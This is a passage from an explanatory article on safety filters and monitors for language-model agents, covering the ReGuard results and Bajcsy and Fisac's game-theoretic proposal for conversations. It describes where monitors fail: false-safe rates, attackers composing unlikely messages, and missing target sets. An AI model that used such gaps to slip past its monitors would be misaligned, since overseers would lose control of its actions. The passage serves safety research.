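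The filter's state is an encoding of the recent history of text observations and the agent's actions. The failure signal comes from the outcome in the world. For a shopping agent, the margin is the user's budget minus the cart total, and for a driving agent it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. A one-billion-parameter language model learns the discounted safety value and serves as both monitor and fallback policy. When the fallback policy writes whole sentences, it adds the safety value of each possible next word fragment to the original model's score, so the text stays fluent but tends toward safer outcomes.

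ReGuard has no adversary. Its value function averages over what may happen next, and the worst-case version appears only in a footnote.

In the driving test, the agent read a description of its surroundings and chose among steering commands. With ReGuard's fallback policy in control throughout, the car reached its goal safely in 77 per cent of runs, compared with 85 per cent for a policy that was given the exact positions. GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning and without special training, did so in 40 per cent. That comparison involves models from 2025, so it provides little evidence about current ones.

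The monitor was much less reliable than the fallback policy. It flagged only 56 per cent of the actions from which the fallback policy would fail to recover, and the other 44 per cent were false-safe errors. The simulator was available here, so a rollout of the fallback policy could have tested whether it would recover. When ReGuard and a conventional guardrail that refuses dangerous actions supervised other language models, the guardrail had fewer failures, but only because each refusal ended the simulation. ReGuard had the higher success rate.

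The shopping agent had to bring the cart's total under 50 dollars before checkout by removing at most five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o, a much larger model with no training for the task. The small Llama models succeeded with four or five, but eight carts are too few to rank the models.

In the third environment, ReGuard could only advise a driver, played by another language model. Its warnings reduced failures from 55 to 25 per cent. With a driver who listened only to advice that sounded urgent, failures fell from 68 to 57 per cent. ReGuard received the correct manoeuvre in its prompt, so this tested how well it could persuade the driver, not whether it could work out what to do.

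Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that training requires a simulator with reliable information about outcomes, which many areas of agents' work still lack.

### The user as the other player

*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) had already proposed a version with an adversary. It describes a conversation as a zero-sum game in which the AI system chooses its outputs and a virtual user chooses the most harmful responses. In the paper's example, a child asks a chatbot for help with preparing food. If the chatbot tells the child to take a bowl, the child may later put a metal one in the microwave. A filter that simulated this future would change the advice to a microwave-safe bowl.

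The monitor could be a safety critic, or it could simulate pessimistic conversations with a trained virtual user, which would make it a gameplay filter for dialogue. The virtual user must take only actions that the system classes as conceivable, given its information about the person. The paper is a proposal and reports no test of either kind of monitor.

Bajcsy and Fisac apply the safety filter theorem to conversations. Under the theorem's usual conditions, a conversation never enters the failure set as long as the user stays within the set of conceivable actions. But this failure set consists of states in which the system infers that the user may have been harmed, so if a remark hurts a user and the system gets no sign of it, the conversation still counts as safe under the theorem. The system would have to learn what harm means from designers' rules, common sense, users' feedback and its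 own observations of a person. Bajcsy and Fisac expect such filters to offer only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future.

The disturbance bound is harder to set for messages than for physical pushes, because messages have no scale like newtons. If the bound allows every possible message and action, it includes a user who deliberately does the opposite of each piece of advice, and the filter will reject nearly every useful answer. If it allows only likely messages, it leaves out an attacker who carefully composes an unlikely one. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest that designers could exclude people who knowingly harm themselves, and could use language models to generate a variety of possible replies. However, a random sample of replies will probably miss the worst one, just as random pushes rarely topple a robot.

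A target set is equally hard to find. A walking robot can hold a stable stance, and a shopping agent is arguably safe once the cart is under budget and nobody can add to it. But a sent email can't be taken back, and a user may act on bad advice a week after the conversation ends. Without a target set, a simulated conversation can show only that no harm occurs within the horizon, which is the same kind of test that let the braking car accelerate toward the wall.

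The fallback policy can't always be to stop. An agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database leaves some records in the old system and some in the new one. Asking a person for help works only if someone answers in time. For this task, the agent could build the new database as a copy and switch over at the end. It could then stop without harm at any point before the switch, and the filter would have only one critical action to judge. For an agent that makes payments or sends messages, almost every action may be critical because the agent can't undo it.
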